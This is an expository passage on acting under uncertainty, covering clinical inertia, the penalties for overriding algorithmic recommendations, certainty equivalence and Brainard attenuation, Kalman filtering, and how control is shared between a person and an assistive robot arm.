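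Measured rates of inertia are high and vary widely. Lebeau and colleagues cite inertia in up to 85% of visits for high blood pressure in some European countries. Almigbal, Alzarah and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, reviewed 25 studies and found rates from 18.1% in Spain to 85.8% in the United States. The studies used different criteria, so this range is weak evidence of which country's doctors are better.

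Delays are more informative than rates. One study in the review used HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. A common target is 7%. The median time before doctors intensified treatment was 17.1 months for patients between 8.0% and 9.9%, and 10.1 months for those above 10%. Some of these patients may have refused more treatment, but neither measurement error nor a relaxed target plausibly explains a ten-month delay for patients above 10%.

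Uncertain readings are a better reason to wait when a patient's blood pressure is closer to the target. According to Lebeau and colleagues, a 2008 study by Kerr and colleagues added doctors' uncertainty about blood pressure readings to the known causes of inertia. Lebeau and colleagues also review a study in which general practitioners asked for more home monitors and easier access to ambulatory monitoring, in which a patient wears a device that takes repeated readings.

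Their concern is reasonable because blood pressure varies from visit to visit. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers, averages 135 with a standard deviation of 10, and his target is below 140. He will be above target at about 31% of visits even though his average is within it. If his doctor rightly leaves his treatment alone, an audit using the 2006 definition will record inertia at each of those visits. If she adds a drug each time, she will overtreat him.

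Repeated readings reduce this problem but don't remove the disagreement. *Clinical inertia in asthma* (Fukuda, Homma and Sagara, 2023) describes a study in which home monitors alerted doctors when a patient's average blood pressure over two weeks was too high. More than half of the doctors reported leaving treatment unchanged because they considered the pressure acceptable. A two-week average is much more reliable than one reading, so these doctors were mainly disputing the target. They may sometimes have been right. In a study of home monitoring quoted by Lebeau and colleagues, Crowley and colleagues found that doctors tended to leave treatment unchanged when pressure was close to an acceptable level and high readings recurred less often.

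Targets should also differ between patients. Esposito, Gentile and colleagues (2013), in *Management of hyperglycemia in type 2 diabetes*, would raise the HbA1c target from 7% to 8% for middle-aged or elderly patients whose diabetes has damaged their large blood vessels, partly because intensive treatment increases the risk of dangerously low glucose. Such a patient with an HbA1c of 7.5% meets his own target, but an audit that uses 7% for everyone would count leaving his treatment unchanged as inertia.

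Lebeau and colleagues propose splitting the concept into appropriate inaction and inappropriate inertia. The first row of the table uses their example, and the other rows apply the distinction to other reasons doctors give.

| Reason for not intensifying | Justified | An error |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic reading may be unrepresentative | The doctor arranges home or ambulatory readings | The patient has already done this twice, and she schedules a third round |
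| The usual target is too strict for this patient | She agrees a different target with him and records it | She calls each result "close enough" without setting a target |
| The patient doesn't want more drugs | He has decided this knowing the risks | She assumes that he would refuse |
| Another problem is more urgent | She treats it and sets a date to return to his blood pressure | She postpones his blood pressure at visit after visit |

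An auditor who sees only the reading and the prescription cannot tell the two columns apart. The auditor also needs the doctor's reason and plan, which is the best argument for asking doctors to write them down. But a written reason can hide inertia, because a doctor who has put off a decision can write that she is waiting for better readings.

The opposite mistake is to continue treatment that a patient no longer needs, which Rodrigo and colleagues call therapeutic momentum. If an audit counts only failures to intensify treatment, an unsure doctor can avoid blame by prescribing more.

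### How a penalty changes the decision

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it went against a recommendation. Their main example is a judge who can detain a defendant (the safe option) or release him (the risky one). Needless detention results in a loss of c_I. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court results in a loss of c_II, plus a personal penalty for the judge, Δ_II, if the program had recommended detention.

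Without the penalty, the judge should release the defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is at most c_I/(c_I + c_II), as for any choice between a safe and a risky option. After a recommendation to detain, the judge instead releases only if it is at most

c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

Suppose both mistakes carry a loss of 1. The threshold for detention is 1/2 without a penalty, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 1/3. Now suppose the program recommends detention, and the judge, who has taken the recommendation into account and also heard the defendant in court, puts the risk at 40%. Release is better, because its expected loss is 0.4 and that of detention is 0.6. But with the penalty, the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the judge detains the defendant. The program had no information from the hearing, and the penalty makes the judge act as if they had learned less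 from it than they did.

The penalty can come from an audit, a malpractice suit, bad publicity or the judge's own psychology. People often mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this has the same effect as an outside penalty if the judge treats the recommendation as the starting point. If losses count double, the added penalty equals the harm from the mistake itself. The judge's threshold is then 1/3 after a recommendation to detain and 2/3 after a recommendation to release, even if nobody audits the decision.

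Outside pressure is usually stronger against the risky mistake. If a judge overrides the program and releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the override, but if the judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test risks a complaint from an insurer, while one who omits a recommended test and misses a disease risks a lawsuit.

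In the earlier dosing example, where the loss is 4 for too little and 10 for too much, the doctor should give 50 if the probability that the patient needs 40 is at most 0.29. If the hospital adds a penalty of 10 for an overdose given against a recommendation of 40, that threshold falls to 4/24, or 0.17. A doctor who puts the probability at 0.2 will then give 40, even though the patient's expected loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 with 40 and 0.2 × 10 = 2 with 50.

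A written reason works differently, because the doctor has to write it whether or not the override turns out well. If writing it counts as a loss of 1, the threshold falls to (4 − 1)/14, or 0.21. If the loss is more than 4, she will follow a recommendation of 40 even when she is certain that the patient needs 50.

Penalties can still improve decisions if the decision-maker's own priorities are wrong. Suppose a doctor treats an overdose as no worse than an underdose, with a loss of 4 for each. Her threshold is 0.5, so she gives 50 too readily. A penalty of 6 for overdoses given against a recommendation of 40 changes her threshold to 4/(4 + 4 + 6), or 0.29, the threshold the hospital wants. The same penalty would make a doctor too cautious if she already weighed the two mistakes correctly. A hospital therefore needs evidence that its doctors underrate a particular harm before it penalises them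 for overriding, and a high override rate alone is not enough.

### Why withholding a recommendation can help

If recommending an option distorts the decision, the program's designer can make the program recommend that option less often, or recommend nothing in uncertain cases. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate both remedies with an example. The judge and the program each have a private score for the defendant, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and release turns out badly if the scores add up to 1 or more. The table shows how often the judge makes the wrong decision, calculated from McLaughlin and Spiess's formulas with a loss of 1 for either kind of mistake. The penalty applies only to bad releases after a recommendation to detain.

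| What the judge receives | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Very large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| "Release" or "detain", each half the time | 12.5% | 13.2% | 18.8% |
| "Release" or "detain", with the best cut-off | 12.5% | 13.2% | 16.7% |
| "Release", "detain" or no recommendation, with the best cut-offs | 8.3% | 8.6% | 10.0% |

Moving the cut-off so that the program recommends detention less often makes almost no difference when the penalty is 1. Allowing the program to make no recommendation helps much more. A judge who sees no recommendation learns that the program's score is in the middle, which is useful even without a penalty. The judge also faces no penalty in those cases. With a very large penalty, results are best when the program recommends detention for only a fifth of defendants and makes no recommendation for two-fifths.

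Withholding can help even when it only removes information. In a second example, the program shows the judge a risk score, and the judge treats any score above 50% as a recommendation to detain. With a penalty of 1, hiding the scores between about 40% and 60% eliminates more than half of the harm the penalty causes. A score near 50% gives the judge little guidance, but a score of 51% is enough to trigger the penalty. Without a penalty, hiding any score would make the judge's decisions worse.

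Withholding looks attractive in both examples because the judge knows as much as the program. It would help less if the judge had little private information. But if the penalty is very large and the program knows much less than the judge, giving any recommendation can be worse than giving none. Withholding also assumes that nobody blames the judge for a bad release when the program was silent. A hospital that withheld uncertain dose recommendations but still investigated every overdose would lose some of the benefit.

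### What a program can learn from overrides

Overrides can also improve the program. In deviation-based learning, a recommender learns what its users know by observing when they depart from its recommendations. If users follow every recommendation, the recommender can no longer learn what they know from their choices.

This can happen even if users are perfectly rational. Suppose the advantage of 50 units over 40 is a + z. The doctor knows a, which depends on how patients like this one respond to insulin, but not z, which the program calculates from thousands of records. The value of z is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. The true value of a is −2, but the program's estimate is 2, so it recommends 50 whenever z is above −2.

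The doctor knows how the program works. When it recommends 50, she infers that z is between −2 and 10, with an average of 4. She therefore expects 50 to be better by 2 and follows the recommendation. When it recommends 40, she infers that z averages −6 and follows that recommendation too. But 50 is better only when z is above 2, so the program is wrong about the 20% of patients whose z is between −2 and 2. Her choices show only that a is between −4 and 6, which is consistent with the program's mistaken estimate.

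Now suppose the program makes no recommendation when it expects the difference between the doses to be less than 3. This happens when z is between −5 and 1, where its average is −2. The doctor then expects 50 to be worse than 40 by 4, so she gives 40. She would have had no preference if the program's estimate of a had been right, so the program can infer from her choice that a is below 2. The share of wrong doses falls immediately from 20% to 5%. The program can lower its estimate to −1, halfway between −4 and 2, and each later case without a recommendation narrows the range again.

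Once the estimate is right, blanks lead to mistakes, because the doctor has to guess for 30% of patients and gets half of them wrong. These mistakes are small because the doses are nearly equally good, but the program should still abstain less as it learns. The program learns only what the doctor believes, so if she is wrong about a, it will copy her mistake.

Making overrides burdensome can prevent the program from correcting even a large error. If its estimate of a had been 8, it would have recommended 50 whenever z was above −8. The doctor would then have expected 40 to be better by 1 and overridden the recommendation, which would have revealed that the estimate was far too high. But if the burden of writing a reason outweighs that benefit of 1, she gives 50 instead. The program is then wrong about half of all patients, and its error can't be detected from her choices. A hospital that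 wants written reasons should therefore keep the form short and pass the answers on to the program's developers.

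## How strongly to correct towards an uncertain target

A doctor whose patient misses his glucose target has to decide how far to change the dose. Suppose the patient had 40 units of insulin yesterday and his glucose this morning is 180 milligrams per decilitre, 40 above the target of 140. Each extra unit lowers his glucose by about 4, so 50 units should bring him to the target. The program recommends 40 units again, which would leave his glucose at 180.

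Engineers call this feedback control, which means measuring the gap to a target, acting, then measuring again. The gain is the share of the gap that one action tries to close. Giving 50 units has a gain of 1, giving 45 has a gain of 0.5, and giving 40 has a gain of 0. An equal split of control between the doctor and the program would also produce a dose of 45, but here one person chooses it. Only some kinds of uncertainty are a reason to lower the gain, although most people's instinct is that she should lower it whenever she is less sure.

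### When uncertainty should not change the correction

Let g be the gap, a the number of extra units and β the effect of each unit. Meals, sleep and other influences add a disturbance u, which averages zero and has variance τ². Tomorrow's gap will be g − βa + u. If the doctor knows β and her loss is the square of the gap, her expected loss is

E[(g − βa + u)²] = (g − βa)² + τ²

The dose doesn't affect τ², so she should give g/β extra units. That is ten units whether the patient's glucose varies by 5 or by 50 from day to day.

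Under certainty equivalence, which Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved in 1956 and 1957, the best action is the one that would be best if every unknown were equal to its expected value. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) gives the conditions as a linear model, a quadratic loss and disturbances that simply add to the outcome. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* explains that the result is convenient because one can work out the best action as if the future were known, then put in the best forecasts.

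The same holds if the doctor is unsure of the gap itself. If she estimates it at 40 with a standard deviation of 20, the extra variance is another constant that no dose affects, so low confidence alone doesn't justify a smaller correction. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) shows this for economic policy with many targets, provided the noise is independent of the evidence about what the policy does.

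Correcting fully towards the best estimate is consistent with the funnel experiment, where correcting every miss doubled the variance. In a stable process, the last miss carries no information about the next, so the best estimate of tomorrow's gap is zero, however large today's was. Doubt about a reading should be accounted for in the estimate, so a doctor who discounts the reading and then also shrinks the dose has counted the same doubt twice. If she weights the program's 40 and her own 50 by their precision and gets 42, she should give 42.

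The distinction helps to explain some conflicting results in economics. In *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999), Batini, Martin and Salmon of the Bank of England report Chow's proof that measurement error should not affect policy if it acts as another additive disturbance. They also report studies by Smets and by Rudebusch in which policy should respond markedly less when there is measurement error. Those studies used simple rules that react directly to measured output and inflation, so the rules themselves have to include the discounting for error that a good estimate would already include.

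Certainty equivalence also fails if the loss is not quadratic. Suppose each milligram below the target is 2.5 times as bad as each milligram above it. The doctor should then accept only a 29% chance (1/3.5) that glucose ends up below 140. If tomorrow's glucose is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, she should aim for 151, and if the standard deviation is 40, for 163. The gain stays at 1, but because she aims higher, a patient already at 140 would get a lower dose.

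### When the effect of acting is uncertain

Now suppose the doctor doesn't know how strongly insulin works in this patient. The effect β has mean β̄ and variance σ², and is independent of u. Her expected loss becomes

(g − β̄a)² + σ²a² + τ²

The middle term grows with the dose, because each extra unit makes the result less predictable. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best action:

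a = β̄g/(β̄² + σ²)

On average, this closes β̄²/(β̄² + σ²) of the gap. With β̄ = 1 and σ = 0.5, that is 1/1.25, or 80%. Economists call this partial correction the attenuation principle and usually credit it to Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), although Montiel Olea and colleagues trace it to a 1962 work by Fisher. Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, put the idea in medical terms: "start with a somewhat smaller dose" (quoted in Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, *A pitfall of cautiousness*).

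If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the doctor should add eight units, for a total of 48. The table shows the expected squared gap, excluding τ², for other degrees of uncertainty. If the dose doesn't change, the expected squared gap is 1,600.

| σ as a share of β̄ | Best share to close | Loss from the best correction | Loss from a full correction |
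|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 94 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 320 | 400 |
| 1 | 50% | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 20% | 1,280 | 6,400 |

Caution makes little difference until σ is about half the average effect. Once σ equals the average effect, a full correction is no better than leaving the dose alone.

The smaller correction leaves an average gap of 8, and the doctor can close most of that the next morning. The Bank of England economists use the term "gradualism" for spreading out a correction like this, and *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* finds that gradual adjustment is generally best when the problem repeats over time.

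The formula pulls the dose towards 40 units because the patient had 40 yesterday and the doctor has seen the result, not because of the program's recommendation. If he had never had insulin, she would be unsure about the effect of every unit, including the first 40.

Brainard noted that the principle can fail if the effect of acting is correlated with the disturbance. Let c be the covariance between β and u. The best action is then (β̄g + c)/(β̄² + σ²). Suppose insulin tends to work better on days when the patient's glucose would have been high anyway, with a correlation of 0.5, and u has a standard deviation of 20. Then c is 0.5 × 2 × 20 = 20, and the best increase is nine units. If u had a standard deviation of 50, c would be 50 and the best increase would be 10.5 units, which is more than a full correction.

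In practice someone has to estimate β, and Montiel Olea and colleagues examine what happens when the estimate has a normally distributed error. The usual method divides the gap by the estimated effect, so an estimate close to zero can produce a dangerously large correction. If the doctor estimated that each unit lowers glucose by 0.5, with a standard error of 2, that method would add 80 units. The cautious formula, with the estimate in place of β̄, would add 4.7 units, and with this standard error it could never add more than ten. With a single target, the usual method has an infinite expected loss unless the true effect is zero, while the cautious formula always does at least as well as making no change.

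Suppose the doctor has two targets, morning and afternoon blood sugar. The morning level is 40 too high, the afternoon level is 40 too low, and extra insulin lowers both equally. Any change in dose helps at one time of day and harms at the other, so the doctor should leave the dose alone. The cautious rule might still change it because of errors in the estimated effects. Montiel Olea and colleagues calculate that, with one instrument and several targets, the rule's expected loss is never more than 10.4% above that of doing nothing. Doing nothing has the best worst case, but they still recommend the cautious rule because it can do much better when the action helps. They also prefer a noisy, unbiased estimate to a precise one with a moderate bias, since the cautious rule allows for noise but can't allow for an unknown bias.

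### When caution calls for a stronger correction

Brainard's result concerns uncertainty about an action's effect. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that uncertainty about how long inflation persists can call for a stronger response. When persistence is uncertain, leaving inflation away from its target makes future inflation harder to predict, just as a large action makes the outcome harder to predict in Brainard's model.

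Suppose the doctor closes a share k of the gap, and a fraction α of the rest is still there on the second morning. She also dislikes large changes in the dose. Her loss is the sum of the squared gaps on both mornings and the square of the correction, measured in glucose. If α has mean ᾱ and variance s², the best share is

k = V/(V + 1), with V = 1 + ᾱ² + s²

If α is exactly 0.8, she should close 62% of the gap. If α has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, she should close 67%. But if there were no penalty for changing the dose, she would close the whole gap whether or not α was uncertain.

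Söderström's result has the same limit. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) explains that it requires the central bank to care about output as well as inflation. If the bank cares only about inflation, certainty equivalence holds in Söderström's model. Pinkwart shows that this in turn depends on assuming that persistence and inflation shocks are independent once inflation is measured from its target. Without that assumption, uncertainty generally changes the interest rate the bank should set even when inflation is on target.

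Tetlow (2018), in *The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, considers a case where inflation persistence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.76 to 1. The average is 0.88, but the central bank does best to act as if persistence were about 0.94, because underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, similarly conclude that the euro area's central bank should raise interest rates earlier under such uncertainty.

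In worst-case planning, or robust control, the planner sets a range for each unknown and picks the action whose worst result is least bad, without assigning probabilities within the range. If the effect of a unit is somewhere between 2 and 6, ten extra units leave the patient at most 20 from his target in either direction, while eight could leave him 24 too high. The worst-case planner therefore gives ten, as would a doctor who ignored the uncertainty.

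Giannoni's *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution* (2002) applied the worst-case criterion to a rule that raises interest rates when inflation or output rises. With known parameters, the best rule raised the rate by 2.2 percentage points for each extra point of inflation, while the worst-case rule raised it by 8.3.

| Rule | Loss if the best estimates are right | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
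| 2.2 points | 2.28 | 3.30 |
| 8.3 points | 2.46 | 3.02 |

If these were the only two possibilities, the stronger rule would be better on average only if the worst case had a probability above about 40%. Giannoni's worst case puts two parameters at the unfavourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals, which is far less likely than that. For anyone willing to use probabilities at all, the stronger rule therefore gives up a lot of average performance to protect against an unlikely case.

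Worst-case planning doesn't always favour strong action. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found that it did in most cases, but in Montiel Olea and colleagues' model it favours doing nothing. The results differ because Giannoni's bank is guarding against a shock that it fails to offset, while in Montiel Olea and colleagues' model the policy itself causes the harm. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, show that a worst-case planner can still forecast and optimise in separate steps, and that doubts about the model change only the forecasts.

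Brainard also assumed that nobody anticipates the correction. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver drop that assumption in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (2020). Suppose everyone foresees a shock that will raise inflation by one point, and each point above target that firms expect adds another point. The central bank closes 80% of any gap between inflation and its target. Firms that understand this expect inflation to end up 0.25 points above target, which widens the gap to 1.25 points. The bank then offsets one point and leaves the 0.25 that firms expected. If firms knew the bank would close the whole gap, it would still offset one point, but inflation would end up on target.

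In this case, caution leaves inflation higher without making the bank's action any smaller. Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than the public does, though this banker would react too strongly to shocks that nobody foresaw. If expectations adjust slowly, the bank can be cautious at first but eventually has to do as much as a bank that ignored uncertainty. A patient's glucose doesn't depend on what anyone expects his doctor to do, so the objection matters little in treating him. It would matter if nurses learned that she always gave 80% of the increase they asked for and began asking for more.

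### A target that drifts

The dose a patient needs can itself change, for example as he recovers from an infection. The doctor then has to work out how much of each surprising reading reflects a real change. The Kalman gain is the weight that a Kalman filter gives to a new reading:

K = P/(P + r)

Here P is the variance of the prediction's error and r is the variance of the reading's error. A reading reduces the variance of the estimate to Pr/(P + r), and a day's drift then adds a variance of q. After many days, P settles where these balance:

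P = Pr/(P + r) + q, which gives P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

Suppose each morning's glucose reading indicates the needed dose with a standard deviation of 5 units, so the variance r is 25. The doctor had estimated 40 units, and today's reading indicates 50.

| Standard deviation of daily drift, in units | Kalman gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 41.8 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 43.3 |
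| 5 | 0.62 | 46.2 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 48.3 |

By certainty equivalence, she should give the full dose in the new estimate. If she is also unsure how strongly extra insulin works, she should apply Brainard's reduction to the change in the estimate. With a drift of 2 units, the estimate rises by 3.3 units. If the standard deviation of insulin's effect is half the average effect, Brainard's reduction multiplies that rise by 0.8, so she would add 0.8 × 3.3 = 2.6 units.

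Economists use the same gain to measure how firmly the public believes in an inflation target. Vansteenberghe reports estimates by Jørgensen and Lansing in which the gain was about 0.3 between 1960 and 1983, averaged about 0.1 over the next 24 years, and was indistinguishable from zero after that. By then, surprises in inflation had almost stopped changing people's view of where inflation would settle. Vansteenberghe points out that this doesn't show that people expected it to settle at the official target.

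### Gaps too small to correct

Changing a dose can add a loss that is the same however small the change, such as the work of a new prescription and the risk that a nurse gives the old dose by mistake. Let F be that loss, on the same scale as the squared gap. If the doctor knows the effect of insulin, fully correcting a gap of g removes a loss of g² but adds F, so it is worth doing only if the size of the gap is larger than √F. With F = 100, she should ignore any gap from −10 to 10, a range called an inaction band.

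Uncertainty about a correction's effect widens the band, because the correction then achieves less. If the best correction closes 80% of the gap on average, it reduces the expected loss by 0.8g², and the limit rises to √(100/0.8), or 11.2. The band narrows if the gap would otherwise last several days. Over four days, a full correction removes a loss of 4g², so the limit falls to 5.

Once a gap is outside the band, the doctor should correct it as strongly as she would without a fixed cost, since that cost is the same for a change of any size. She should stop at the edge of the band only if the cost grows in proportion to the change. A program that recommends 41 units one day and 40 the next may estimate the patient's needs accurately and still give poor advice, because such a small change may not justify the fixed cost.

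### Actions that teach

When a doctor knows a dose's effect and is uncertain only about disturbances added to it, every dose is equally informative, because she can subtract the known effect from the result. If she doesn't know the effect, a larger change in dose can teach her more about it. Engineers call the problem of controlling a system while learning about it dual control.

Suppose each unit lowers this patient's glucose by either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and the effect stays the same from week to week. Because his glucose varies from day to day, the doctor can tell which effect he has only if the two predicted readings are at least 40 apart. Eight extra units would bring him to 164 or 132, which are too close to tell apart. Ten would bring him to 160 or 120, which are just far enough apart.

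If this is the only correction he will need, eight units are better than ten, with an expected loss of 320 rather than 400. But if he will need another correction of the same size next week, giving eight units each time has a total expected loss of 640. Giving ten units today has an expected loss of 400, but next week she will know the effect and can close the gap exactly, so the total stays at 400.

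The argument for a bigger dose is weaker if she can learn more safely. Keeping the patient on 48 units for four mornings and averaging the readings would halve the effect of daily variation, enough to tell 164 from 132. A larger test dose makes most sense when decisions can't wait and an overshoot would do little harm.

Learning also makes it harder to plan ahead, because the best correction depends on β̄ and σ², which both change as evidence arrives. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) shows that a plan fixed at the start generally differs even from the average of the actions a policymaker would take if they revised the plan along the way.

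### The best response to each kind of uncertainty

The responses below assume a quadratic loss except where the table says otherwise.

| Situation | Best response |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances will affect the outcome | Close the whole estimated gap |
| The reading may be wrong | Improve the estimate, then close the whole estimated gap |
| A miss in one direction is worse | Aim to the safer side of the target, further if outcomes vary more |
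| The effect of acting is uncertain | Close a share β̄²/(β̄² + σ²) of the gap |
| The gap may last longer than expected | Close more of it, if the cost of acting had limited the correction |
| Nobody can give credible probabilities | Choose the action with the least bad worst case, which may be a larger or a smaller correction |
| Other people anticipate the correction | Commit in advance to closing the whole gap |
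| The target drifts | Move the estimate by the Kalman gain, then act on it |
| Each action has a fixed cost | Ignore small gaps and correct large ones as usual |
| The action will reveal its own effect | Make a larger change if later decisions will benefit and there is no safer way to learn |

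## Sharing control between a person and a machine

When a person and a machine steer the same robot arm, both act many times a second, unlike a doctor who corrects a dose alone and waits until morning for the result. The arm can make only one movement at a time, so its designers have to decide how much the person and the machine each contribute to that movement.

Robotic arms can help people with paralysis eat or pick things up. People usually control them with a joystick that moves in two directions, but the arm's hand can move in three directions and turn in three more, so the person has to keep switching what the joystick controls. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews in which users of these arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. In shared autonomy,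 the robot infers from the joystick which object the person wants and adds its own movement towards it. This added movement is a recommendation that takes effect before the person can accept or reject it.

### Blending two commands

The usual rule is a weighted average:

executed action = αh + (1 − α)m

Here h is the person's command, m is the machine's, and α is the person's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose a cup is straight ahead of a robot arm. The person steers the arm forward at 4 centimetres a second but drifts left at 2, while the machine would steer it straight forward at 4. If α is 0.5, the arm moves forward at 4 and left at 1.

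*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) named this policy blending and showed that it covers many earlier kinds of assistance. For example, a robot that takes over once its hand is close to an object switches α, the person's share of control, from 1 to 0. The paper itself uses α for the machine's share, and later papers use it for either.

Averaging two good movements can produce a bad one, even though the formula looks like the one for combining two estimates of a dose. If the person steers right to avoid a vase and the robot steers left, equal shares take the arm straight into it. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem in its own system. Equal shares can also stop the arm, for example when the person pulls back at 4 centimetres a second while the robot pushes forward at the same speed. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can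 always get out of such a standstill unless the robot exactly cancels every command she could give, but she may have to steer somewhere she doesn't want to go.

### Measuring confidence in the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the machine's share should grow with its confidence that it has predicted the right goal. In their experiments they measured confidence by distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

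where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres and the hand is 10 from a cup, the confidence is 0.75. If the machine's share equals its confidence, the person keeps only a quarter of the control.

Distance to a goal is a misleading measure of what a person wants when they reach past one object for another. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) tested this measure in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, using a simulated robot arm whose list of possible goals did not include the one the person wanted. The path to that goal passed close to a listed one, so the robot took control and steered towards the listed goal, and the person had to fight it.

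The robot can instead use the whole path so far to work out a probability for each goal:

probability of a goal ∝ e^(−extra cost)

The extra cost compares the path so far, plus the best way on from here to that goal, with the best path to it from the start. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to the cup, the cup is an unlikely goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) defines confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely goals. It is 0 when all the goals are equally likely and 1 when one is certain.

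The gap is misleading when the person wants something that isn't on the list. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so one goal can get nearly all the probability even if it explains the movements badly, as long as the others explain them worse. Zurek and colleagues showed this with a path that led directly to an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to almost 1, which would have left the person with no control.

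They therefore measure how well the most likely goal explains the person's movements, whatever the other goals are. Leaving out a small constant, their measure is

β̂ = tk/(2 × extra cost)

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can move. The person's share is α = min(1, 1/β̂). The table compares the two measures for a robot that knows only about a cup and a bottle, after ten steps in three dimensions.

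| Person is reaching for | Extra cost if the goal is the cup | Extra cost if it is the bottle | Person's share, from the gap | Person's share, from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup, a little unsteadily | 3 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| A bowl that is not on the list | 18 | 23 | 0.01 | 1 |

The two extra costs differ by 5 in both rows, so the probabilities are the same, and the robot takes over even when the person wants the bowl. The fit measure gives her full control in that case.

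### How eagerly the robot should take over

Designers also have to choose how fast the machine's share of control rises with its confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people guide a robot to one of two objects with their arm movements. A timid version of the robot never took full control, while an aggressive one took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. They also controlled whether the robot's first prediction was right.

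When the prediction was wrong, the timid version was clearly faster. When it was right, the aggressive version was faster on hard tasks and about the same on easy ones. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive version would save time overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This implies a wrong takeover lost about five times as much time as a right one saved (0.84/0.16 = 5.25). The figure is rough because the study had only eight users, but designers can set the threshold the same way, by comparing the time lost to wrong takeovers with the time saved by right ones.

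Speed did not fully explain people's preferences. On easy tasks, some preferred the timid version even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. A later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concluded that the division of control should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

### When the robot doesn't know the goal

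Zurek and colleagues tested their fit measure with 11 people, most of whom had a technical background. Because of the pandemic, participants steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. They had to reach a goal on the robot's list, reach one that was not on it, and pour from a cup at an unlisted place. They did each task without help, with distance-based blending, and with the fit measure. Before each task they saw the path the arm was supposed to follow, so the researchers could measure how far participants strayed from it.

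For the listed goal, the fit measure required fewer key presses than steering without help and kept the arm closer to the path, doing about as well as distance-based blending. For the two unlisted tasks, it beat distance-based blending on both counts. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about five times in 10,000 for key presses and five times in 1,000 for accuracy. On these unlisted tasks, it did no better than steering without help, as one would expect if the robot had handed back control.

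Handing back control also let the robot learn. When no listed goal fits the person's movements, the robot can ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to its list. After five demonstrations of each unlisted task, people needed fewer key presses with the robot's help than without it. The help did not make the simple reaching task more accurate.

The measure has a serious weakness, which Zurek and colleagues acknowledge. A very unsteady person who wants a listed goal can look like someone who wants an unlisted one. The robot may then stop helping a person with a tremor, who probably needs help more than the participants did.

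### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani and colleagues object that blending makes the robot wait to help until it is fairly sure of one goal. Suppose a cup is 40 centimetres ahead and 10 to the left, a bottle is 40 ahead and 10 to the right, and the person is equally likely to want either. The gap between the probabilities is zero, so a robot that uses this gap to decide how much to help does nothing, even though moving forward would help with both goals. Moving 10 centimetres straight ahead cuts the average distance to the two objects from 41.2 centimetres to 31.6, while moving 10 centimetres towards the cup cuts it to 32.0.

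Their robot therefore chooses the action a that minimises the expected cost over all the goals:

Σ p(g) × Q_g(a)

where p(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the total cost of taking action a now and then continuing to g in the best way. If the cup and the bottle were directly to the left and right of the hand, no movement would help with both, and the robot would wait as a blending robot does.

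The same reasoning applies to an insulin pump. If the patient needs either 40 or 50 units over the day and the program can't determine which, it can still start at 1.7 units an hour, the rate for 40, because he needs at least that much either way.

The exact calculation is too slow to run while the arm is moving, since the robot would have to allow for everything it might later learn from the person. Javdani and colleagues instead have the robot plan as if it will learn the goal a moment later. A robot that plans this way never asks a question or moves just to find out what the person wants, even when the answer would be useful. They accept this because the person's steering reveals the goal anyway. The robot also has to infer the goal from the joystick alone. If it counted the arm's movement as evidence, it would become more confident in a goal just because the arm was already moving towards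 it.

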